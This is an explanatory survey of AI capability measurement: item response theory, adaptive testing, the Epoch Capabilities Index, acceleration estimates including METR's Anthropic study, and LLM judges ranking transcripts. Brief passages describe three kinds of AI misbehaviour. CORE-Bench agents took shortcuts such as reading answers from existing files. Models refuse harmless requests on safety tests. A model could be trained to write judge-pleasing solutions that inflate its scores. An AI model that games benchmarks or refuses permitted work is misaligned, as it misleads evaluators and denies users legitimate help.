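All these methods assume that questions that were hard for earlier models will be similarly hard for new ones. Over a few months, this seems to hold well enough for ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used older agents' results to select tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. Over three and a half months, the number of agents doubled, and many of the new ones used new software around the model. The selected tasks still ranked agents with a correlation of 0.921, 0.01 below the baseline. But a large jump in capability could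 make the selected tasks too easy, according to the study.

The range of scores a benchmark produces goes out of date faster than its ranking of models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose questions were chosen, using models available on 24 August 2026, to produce scores between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The questions still ranked the newer models correctly.

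A new kind of model may also do better on some questions than its overall ability suggests. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 66 models' results on 1,055 programming-contest problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. It estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems, then used that estimate to predict results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with the predicted 18%.

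With a slope of 1, that is a difference of 0.4 on the ability scale. An adaptive test would therefore rate such a model higher if it used mostly hard problems than if it used mostly easy ones. The effect shrank by about two thirds without OpenAI's models, so it may not apply to every developer.

Slopes are harder to estimate reliably than difficulties. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two random halves and estimated the slopes separately in each. The 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half kept, on average, only 28% of that steepness in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another, because some had looked steep by luck. Adding a prior that discouraged extreme slopes raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Adaptive testing is especially vulnerable to overestimated slopes because it selects questions with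 steep slopes and the information formula squares them.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* recommends choosing questions by difficulty alone. When selection also used slopes, the short tests ranked models less faithfully, and the correlation fell by about 0.02 on multilingual school mathematics and 0.10 to 0.11 on MMLU. Earlier models' average accuracy on each question worked about as well as a fitted difficulty.

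But a test that ignores slopes and selects questions by difficulty alone might give mislabelled questions to the best models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that when strong models keep disagreeing with a wrong answer key, the error can show up in a standard item response model as high difficulty or a shallow slope. Fluid Benchmarking, which uses slopes, included an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions in a 100-question MMLU test, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

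Adaptive selection can also do worse than random selection. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test with 11,435 questions, Spagliardi and colleagues found that about 556 random questions ranked models with a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions. They had only 19 models for estimating the question parameters, which may partly explain the result, but adaptive selection worked on a biology test with equally few models.

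### One ability or several

A single ability score makes sense only if models that are better at some questions tend to be better at the rest. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this assumption may be more reasonable for language models than for people, because the models all learn by predicting internet text. Hofmann and colleagues found some support for it within individual benchmarks, where allowing two to five abilities instead of one did not consistently improve the fit.

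The assumption of a single ability failed badly across benchmarks. One model that Hofmann and colleagues tested, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. But when they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to questions that followed the general upward trend. Fitting one ability across benchmarks can therefore produce a smooth rising curve that hides a real decline.

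Safety tests have the same problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Whether such a model counts as safer depends on which benchmark the questions come from, so a single score could reward needless refusals.

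### When every question is too easy

No selection method can find a suitable question if the benchmark does not contain one. If a model already answers almost every question correctly, even the best question available gives almost no information about its ability.

Land and Bikel found that every generative model they tested gave the same answer, usually the correct one, to 8% of the questions in seven benchmarks. Before testing, Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly. Removing such questions saves money but does not let a benchmark measure improvement beyond its hardest questions.

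Scoring models by estimated ability can make it harder to see that they are close to a benchmark's maximum score. On one set of 1,000 harmful prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but Spagliardi and colleagues estimated that those 67 models' abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that fails 43 prompts is clearly less safe on this test than one that fails a single prompt, but the difference between failing one prompt and failing two could easily be luck, even if the ability scale places those models far apart.

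A test can also stop giving useful information about very strong models. If none of the earlier models solved a group of questions, the item response model gives them all practically the same maximum difficulty. The program would soon give a much stronger new model only these questions, without being able to tell which were harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly re-estimating the questions' parameters with results from newer models.

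## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Once a model can answer all of a benchmark's questions, no selection of them can measure further progress, so tracking progress over several years takes several benchmarks. Their scores can't be compared directly. A score of 60% on school mathematics reflects a very different level of ability from 60% on research mathematics, and few models have informative scores on both.

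In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on a single scale by using models that had been tested on more than one of them. Most of these researchers work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How overlapping tests link models

The method uses the S-shaped curve of the item response model but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

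score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. As with single items, a score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a shallow slope, because scores on it climb slowly over a wide range of capability. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

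C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Suppose three invented models take two tests, each with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 90% | 10% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model's capability is also 0. The middle model scores 90% on that test, which puts its capability ln(9), or 2.2 units, higher. Its capability is 2.2 units below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 4.4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4.4. The middle model's scores on both tests put the old and new models on the same scale, even though those two have no test in common.

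Giving both models both tests would have added little information. The formula predicts that the old model would score 1.2% on the hard test and the new model 98.8% on the easy one. With scores this close to 0% and 100%, a few lucky answers would change the estimated gap a great deal.

The example takes the slopes as known, but in practice they have to be estimated from the data. If the hard test's slope were 2, the new model would be at 3.3 instead of 4.4, and the four scores in the table would fit equally well. A second linking model could help distinguish between the two slopes. If it scored 95% on the easy test, it should score 19% on the hard test with a slope of 1, and 33% with a slope of 2. The method therefore needs many models that have taken several of the same benchmarks.

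### The data and the yearly gain

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected the other results from outside sources, which did not always test models in the same way. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

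The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54 and most results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

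A gain of 0.55 units would take a model from 50% to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, or from 50% to 90% on one with a slope of 4. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gains with the gaps between familiar models. A year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and one whole unit is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They concede that people's impressions of these models are vague and also depend on speed and price, which the scale does not measure.

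The published index uses larger numbers and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the original units equals roughly 24 of these points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

### Forecasts and the arrival of reasoning models

To test how well the trend could predict progress, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models released before September 2024 and extended it by a year. Its predictions were slightly too low. The researchers had deliberately chosen that date as the worst case, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that month. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and every model that set a new record after the start of October was a reasoning model. The method is limited because it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

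Extending the full trend gave a forecast capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The index data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 allow an early check. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, a gain of 13 points a year gives 161 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The conversion from capability units to index points is rough because the benchmarks and models have changed, but the forecast was still close after ten months.

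### Looking for acceleration

A long series of scores on one scale also lets researchers test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, where they knew whether an acceleration had occurred. Their program fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint and reported an acceleration if the second was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months of the change. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a positive result from this method is only a reason to investigate further.

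On the real data, the program put the breakpoint in April 2024, with improvement of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. The breakpoint came five months before the first reasoning models, so either something else contributed or the method cannot date a change very precisely.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It compared eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, an exponential and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The analysts fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on new models from the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

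They did this for the index and three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a scale built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. The first three showed clear signs of acceleration, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for that setting. However, it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

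Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. The line for reasoning models also started almost 5 points higher in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch cautions that reasoning may not be the only cause, because around the same time developers also began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts.

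### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to examine whether the company was improving its models faster than before. METR's staff saw a large amount of internal data, but Anthropic had the right to redact the public report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

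METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

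The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

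Epoch's public scores allow a rough comparison of rates of improvement. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 in June 2026, or 22 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic released nothing that scored higher before 1 September 2026, and ending the calculation on that date instead of in June lowers the second rate to 17 points a year and the ratio to 1.3. Moving the end date by a few months therefore affects the result as much as the choice of method does.

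Some of Anthropic's gain also came from catching up. Its best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and led the index by June 2026. Epoch's data for the best models across all developers fit a straight line from September 2024 onwards, with no second acceleration. That series ends before Anthropic's newest models and excludes unreleased ones, so it does not contradict METR.

The two indexes may also measure somewhat different things. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), could not get a clear explanation of how they differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the upper end. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR warned its own finding might hold only for well-specified tasks that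 a program or a language model can grade.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Saying that progress has doubled in speed only makes sense if 10 points represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Benchmark scores cannot establish this. If someone replaces every capability C with e^C and adjusts each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores and the ranking of the models stay the same. But three evenly spaced models at 1, 2 and 3 move to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steady progress now looks like rapid acceleration.

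The even spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data equally well. With the straight line, going from 50% to 60% takes the same gain in capability as going from 85% to 95%, while with the S-shaped curve the second step takes three times as much as the first. The overall trend may look similar under both, but the data do not show which spacing is right.

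This objection applies to Epoch's comparison of 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two rates come from different parts of the scale, about 137 to 162 for reasoning models and about 123 to 136 for non-reasoning models. If a point above 137 represented slightly less than half as much progress as a point below it, the two groups would be improving at the same rate. The initial jump is better supported, because reasoning models scored higher than non-reasoning models available at the same time.

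One reply is that the fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, yet capability still rises in nearly a straight line over time. This is some evidence for the scale, because such a simple pattern would be a surprising coincidence if the scale were badly distorted. But people design new benchmarks to suit current models, and a steady supply of slightly harder tests could also help produce the steady rise.

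Smoothly rescaling an index can make progress seem to speed up gradually, but it cannot create a sharp break. If the index starts rising twice as fast on a particular day, it also does so on that day after any smooth rescaling, because the scale is stretched by almost the same amount just before and just after. But in practice, analysts need months of noisy scores to measure a rate, and by then the models have moved to another part of the scale, where the stretching may differ. A new group of benchmarks could also change the scale abruptly.

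Researchers also point to agreement between measures. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the index to check a faster trend in time horizons, since both sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon well from its capability (R² of 0.85). This agreement makes a fault in one data set less likely. It is weaker evidence about the unit, because the measures match only after taking the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, so the same models trace a nearly straight line on a graph of capability and a sharply accelerating curve on a graph of time horizons.

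The measures are not fully independent either. Epoch's mathematics scale shares benchmarks with the main index, and all three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. Both subjects are convenient for training as well as testing because answers are easy to check automatically. A real acceleration in these subjects could appear in all three measures without extending to other kinds of work.

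Some useful comparisons require only a ranking of the models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 150.9 in April 2026. Stretching the scale would not change this eight-month lag, though the lag still depends on the choice of benchmarks and on errors in the scores. Claims about how long one developer takes to match another are therefore safer than claims about how much faster anyone is improving.

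### The choice of benchmarks

Dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the trend, but a deliberate change in the mix could matter more. If new benchmarks mostly test coding, coding will count for more in the index, and models that are good at it will seem to have improved in general. A benchmark can also gain weight by accident, because the method treats each one as a single item. Splitting a mathematics test in half roughly doubles its influence, though the questions are the same. Fitting individual questions would avoid this, but developers often publish only total scores.

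Ho and colleagues checked whether developers' attention to certain benchmarks had inflated the results. They compared recent benchmarks that leading developers reported in their announcements with others that the developers did not report. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is not clear evidence of inflation. However, with only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

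Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain. Few models score well on them, so most of the data come from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The formula also has no guessing parameter, so with a slope of 1 it places a model that scores 25% by guessing only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty.

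### Several abilities in one number

The single capability score predicts most results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Burnham (2025), cited by Ho and colleagues, looked for separate patterns in almost the same data. The main pattern corresponded to general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ considerably on a particular job, and a customer who wants help with code would learn more from a few coding benchmarks than from the index.

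The same compression can distort trends, as when a single ability score hid Amber-6.7B's decline in truthfulness. Ho and colleagues suggest a version with several dimensions as future work. It would need more overlapping scores than the current one, because it would have to estimate several abilities for each model.

### Elo ratings from votes

Elo ratings, which chess players have long used, offer a way to compare models without a fixed set of questions. On the website LMArena, people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. A rating difference then gives the expected share of wins:

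P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the votes, and one that leads by 400 should win 91%. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the index, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Ratings can also be used to compare models that were never matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time.

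The scale has no maximum, because a better model can always beat the current best one. Its unit also has a clear meaning, since each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning against any given opponent by ten. On Epoch's index, by contrast, one unit changes the odds of success by a different factor on each benchmark, depending on that benchmark's slope.

But an Elo rating shows only how a model compares with other models. If all of them improved equally, their win rates and the gaps between their ratings would stay the same. The rating doesn't show whether a model can solve a given problem, while the index estimates both how difficult benchmarks are and how capable models are. Votes also measure what people prefer. Someone comparing two long proofs may be unable to tell which is correct and choose the clearer one, so a real gain in mathematics might bring few extra wins. Ho and colleagues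 also note that Elo ratings need a constant supply of new votes, while their method reuses existing benchmark results.

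## Comparing models on tasks they all solve

Voters on LMArena can prefer one correct answer to another, but a right-or-wrong test gives both answers the same score. When the best models solve nearly every item on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is more able. This is the case for almost half of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined. The models' solutions may still differ, since one model might go straight to the fault in a program while another tries ten fixes before one works. These differences are preserved in a transcript, the full record of an attempt, including any visible reasoning and tool use.

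*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (Hamada, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transcripts of correct solutions can predict how well a model will do on harder tasks.

### Simulating a saturated benchmark

They grouped models by half-year of release, usually eight to a group, and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. In science and mathematics, the models answered questions from tests such as GPQA Diamond and recent mathematics competitions. In coding and cybersecurity, they worked as agents with tools on benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

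An item counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group all solved it on their first attempt. Hamada and colleagues used the remaining, harder items to measure every model's ability with an item response model. Without using those results, they then tried to predict each new model's ability from its transcripts on up to 100 saturated items. They used only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so they could not base a prediction on items the model had failed.

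The baseline assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier group, which is the best guess if all the scores are perfect.

### Four ways to read a transcript

The method that took the least compute measured features of the text, such as its length, hedging phrases, self-corrections and number of tool calls. A regression fitted to the earlier models then estimated ability from these features. Another method did the same with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's content. In absolute scoring, a judge model took one transcript at a time and rated, from 1 to 10, the capability of the model that produced it.

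In pairwise judging, a judge model compared two correct solutions to the same task and had to identify which came from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, because judge models often favour an answer because of its position. The judge was one of the three strongest earlier models, so it was often weaker than the models it assessed.

If a new model wins w of n comparisons with an earlier model, the method first calculates

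ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Adding 1 to both counts keeps the result finite when one model wins every time. The new model's estimated ability is then

θ(new) = θ(earlier) + ℓ/k

where k is the judge's sensitivity to differences in ability. Hamada and colleagues estimated k from comparisons between earlier models, whose abilities they already knew. A new model that wins 74 of 98 comparisons has an ℓ of ln(75/25), or 1.1. If k is 1, it is 1.1 units more able than its opponent. If k is 0.5, it is 2.2 units more able, because a less sensitive judge produces the same win rate only when the gap is larger. The final estimate averages over all opponents and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge's choices matched known differences in ability.

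### Results for 16 models

The table gives the mean squared error of each method's predictions. Lower is better.

| Subject | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
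| All four | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut squared error to about a fifth of the baseline's, so a typical prediction was off by 0.5 units of ability instead of 1.2. It was the only method with a significant overall gain on the study's main test, which also penalises confident wrong predictions. Embeddings and absolute scoring also beat the baseline significantly on squared error, but only by about a quarter.

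The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. This may be because agents' transcripts are long and agents can reach the same result in very different ways, while a solution to a science question may be only a few lines. The subject matter could also explain the difference, since all the agent tasks were in coding and cybersecurity. Coding transcripts predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those subjects' own transcripts did, but mathematics transcripts predicted coding ability with 18 times the error of coding transcripts.

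The baseline is easy to beat when models are improving quickly, because it assumes that new models are no better on average than earlier ones. In coding, average ability rose from about 0.3 in late 2025 to 1.3 in early 2026. If a forecaster had known the new average and assigned it to all eight early-2026 models, the error would have been about 0.11, the same as for pairwise judging. The late-2025 models differed more from one another, so assigning them all their group's average would have given an error of about 0.62, compared with 0.17 for pairwise judging. These figures are rough because they come from ability estimates that include the easier items. They suggest that the judge distinguished between the late-2025 coding models, but that much of its success in early 2026 came from detecting that the whole group had improved.

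Pairwise judging did worse under a stricter definition of saturation. Some weaker models had failed items that the three strongest earlier models solved, so the models did not all contribute transcripts for the same tasks. When Hamada and colleagues kept only items that every model in both groups had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It was 19% of the baseline's in coding and 40% in cybersecurity, but 81% in mathematics and 118% in science. There is little evidence that a judge can tell how able models are from short questions that they all solve.

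### Which parts of a transcript matter

Hamada and colleagues removed parts of the transcripts and repeated the predictions to find where the useful information was. Removing the first, middle or last third usually made little difference. In coding, predictions from any single third alone beat the baseline. In cybersecurity, only predictions from the last third did, and removing that third made predictions significantly worse.

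The kind of content mattered more than its position. Pairwise judging relied heavily on the models' reasoning and tool calls, and hiding the reasoning noticeably weakened its predictions. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models usually withhold the reasoning, and these are the models outside evaluators most want to assess.

Hamada and colleagues therefore tried the method on coding transcripts from six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning hidden for every model. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six, by varying amounts, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline. A judge can probably learn a good deal from an agent's commands and their results without seeing its reasoning, but would have much less to judge in a closed model's answer to a science question.

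### Periods when the predictions failed

Science and mathematics had enough older results to repeat the test for five half-year periods each, starting in early 2024. In four of these ten cases, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline. Three of the four were in mathematics, including early 2026, when pairwise judging had an error of 0.57 and the baseline had an error of 0.41.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the new models. Across the eight mathematics models, the judge's mean squared error was 0.24 for the three without this kind of reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. The judge underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, so unfamiliar reasoning text was not the only cause. The regression on text features had a far larger error, 578 across all eight models, probably because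 it had to extrapolate from transcripts without such reasoning.

The judge missed most of the sudden gain from a new training method, which is when an evaluator would most want a warning. More transcripts might not help, because a judge that misreads a new style will misread it in every transcript. In mathematics in early 2026, predictions got worse as the judge saw more items.

Within a group, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest earlier one. But the earlier models used for comparison must be reasonably recent. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with comparison models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the ability of newer models by other means, so judging transcripts can only delay the need for harder tests.

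### Whether better-looking work means more ability

A physics question about the two possible energies of a simple quantum system shows what the judge may be responding to. GPT-OSS-20B, with an ability of 0.01, recalled the standard result and answered in 722 characters. GLM-5.2, with an ability of 1.71, derived it in 2,141 characters. The pairwise judge chose GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, while absolute scoring gave both models a 6.

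The judge picked the right model, but GLM-5.2's derivation contained a mistake. After finding the values +1 and −1, it gave the sum of their squares as 1 instead of 2. None of the four verdicts mentioned the error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of judge models, which may overlook faulty steps when the final answer is right. Every transcript in Hamada and colleagues' comparisons has a correct final answer, so the weakness could affect any of them.

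Length can also sway a judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places better on one set of questions and up to 3 places better in longer conversations. This may be partly because longer answers were more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effects of length and completeness by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Three of the five judges favoured longer answers regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded completeness.

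Judges can also be biased for or against their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with other models' answers that two separate judge models had rated about equally good. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, whereas it consistently chose a given answer in 43% of pairs when both came from other models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. This bias probably had little effect on the transcript study, where removing every case of a model judging itself left the results unchanged.

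A judge's preference for long, careful-looking solutions can help, as long as more able models tend to write them. Comparisons between earlier models measure how closely the judge's choices follow ability, whatever the reason for those choices. The judge also seems to use more than length, since the text-feature method included length and predicted much less accurately. But the calibration works only while the link between style and ability stays the same. Reasoning models changed that link by accident, and a developer could change it on purpose by training a model to write the kind of solution that judges prefer. The model's estimated ability would then rise even if it solved no more of the hard tasks.

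### SEAL's knockout tournament

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, also used a judge model to compare answers on saturated benchmarks, but aimed to make fewer comparisons. With eight models, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements per task. SEAL first has the judge sort the eight answers into rough tiers, then runs a knockout tournament. The judge votes on fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and on a checklist. After close matches, a model adds more specific checks. On one programming task, a vague item about untested details became a check that the program rejects 3.0 when the task asks for an integer.

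SEAL needed about 12 calls per task. On HumanEval it cost $59, compared with $174 for judging every pair. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from judging every pair, and both methods ranked the same model first on all four benchmarks.

The full comparisons used the same judge, GPT-5.5, so this agreement shows that SEAL approximates their rankings efficiently, but not that the rankings reflect ability. Any bias the judge has toward a certain style would affect both methods. On GSM8K, both ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first and GPT-5 seventh out of eight, although GPT-5 scored above every Anthropic model of its time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 may have ranked low only because it explained its answers more briefly.

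Two of the four benchmarks were also not very saturated for the models tested. On a set of tool-use tasks, ordinary scores already ranged from 65% to 87%, and on MMLU one model was more than 20 points behind the rest. SEAL's agreement with the full comparisons was highest on these two benchmarks and lowest on GSM8K, where ordinary scores were within 2 points of each other and finer judging would have been most useful.

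Hamada and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they checked the judge's preferences against results on harder tasks. Their method is expensive, at $55 to $105 for each half-year group, but about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

### Using transcripts without estimating ability

Differences between correct solutions can matter even if they don't predict performance on harder tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. A customer choosing a coding agent might care more about whether maintainers would accept its solutions than about its estimated ability.

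Transcripts can also show that an agent reached a correct answer without doing the task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Among its 45 tasks, they found 15 with errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. These problems had been hard to spot while agents were too weak to reach them.

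On the corrected benchmark, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. Across repeated runs, agents still differed in how consistently they solved each task and how much text they used. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one set of tools and instructions and 51.3% with another, so an agent's transcript reflects that software as well as the model. A judge that compares two models needs transcripts from the same setup, or it may attribute a difference in tools to the models.

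## Building tests with known levels of difficulty

Reading transcripts only delays the need for a new test. If the designers of that test know what makes an item harder, they can produce or label items at many levels of difficulty and report the level each model reaches, rather than write another fixed set of questions just beyond the reach of current models.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue that specialists should build such tests, in a separate discipline they call model metrology, after the science of measurement. Scientists made their own microscopes and telescopes for centuries, until the instruments became so complex that specialists took over. The community that builds language models still builds most of the tests for them. Saxon and colleagues want tests that cover a concrete task with clear rules, generate new items instead of reusing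 a fixed set, and are easy for other people to run with their own models and rules.

### Counting until the model fails

In a procedurally generated test, a program creates items according to a rule. In May 2026, Dai and Fan introduced a very simple one in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* to measure what they call Stable Counting Capacity. The model has to count the letters in a string such as "a, a, a, a". The test began with 16 strings of roughly 32 letters each. If the average error was below 5% of the length, the program moved on to longer strings. Once a model failed, the program located its limit by trying lengths between the last one it passed and the one it failed.

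This rule let a model pass at 400 items even if its answers were off by 19 on average. In the revised study, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), Dai and Fan accepted only exact answers. Their program tests one string of every length, starting with a single item. It then finds the length that best separates shorter strings, where the model is usually right, from longer ones, where it is usually wrong. That length is the model's counting capacity.

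Because the program uses the whole record, an isolated mistake doesn't end the test. Guessing also helps very little, because a model that had lost count and guessed among 20 plausible numbers would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting most of nine lengths right.

Dai and Fan tested 205 models without tools, many of them with reasoning both on and off. Every model whose limit they could determine lost count, at a median of 50 items. The highest limit was 627 items, although the test could have continued to 3,000.

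| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

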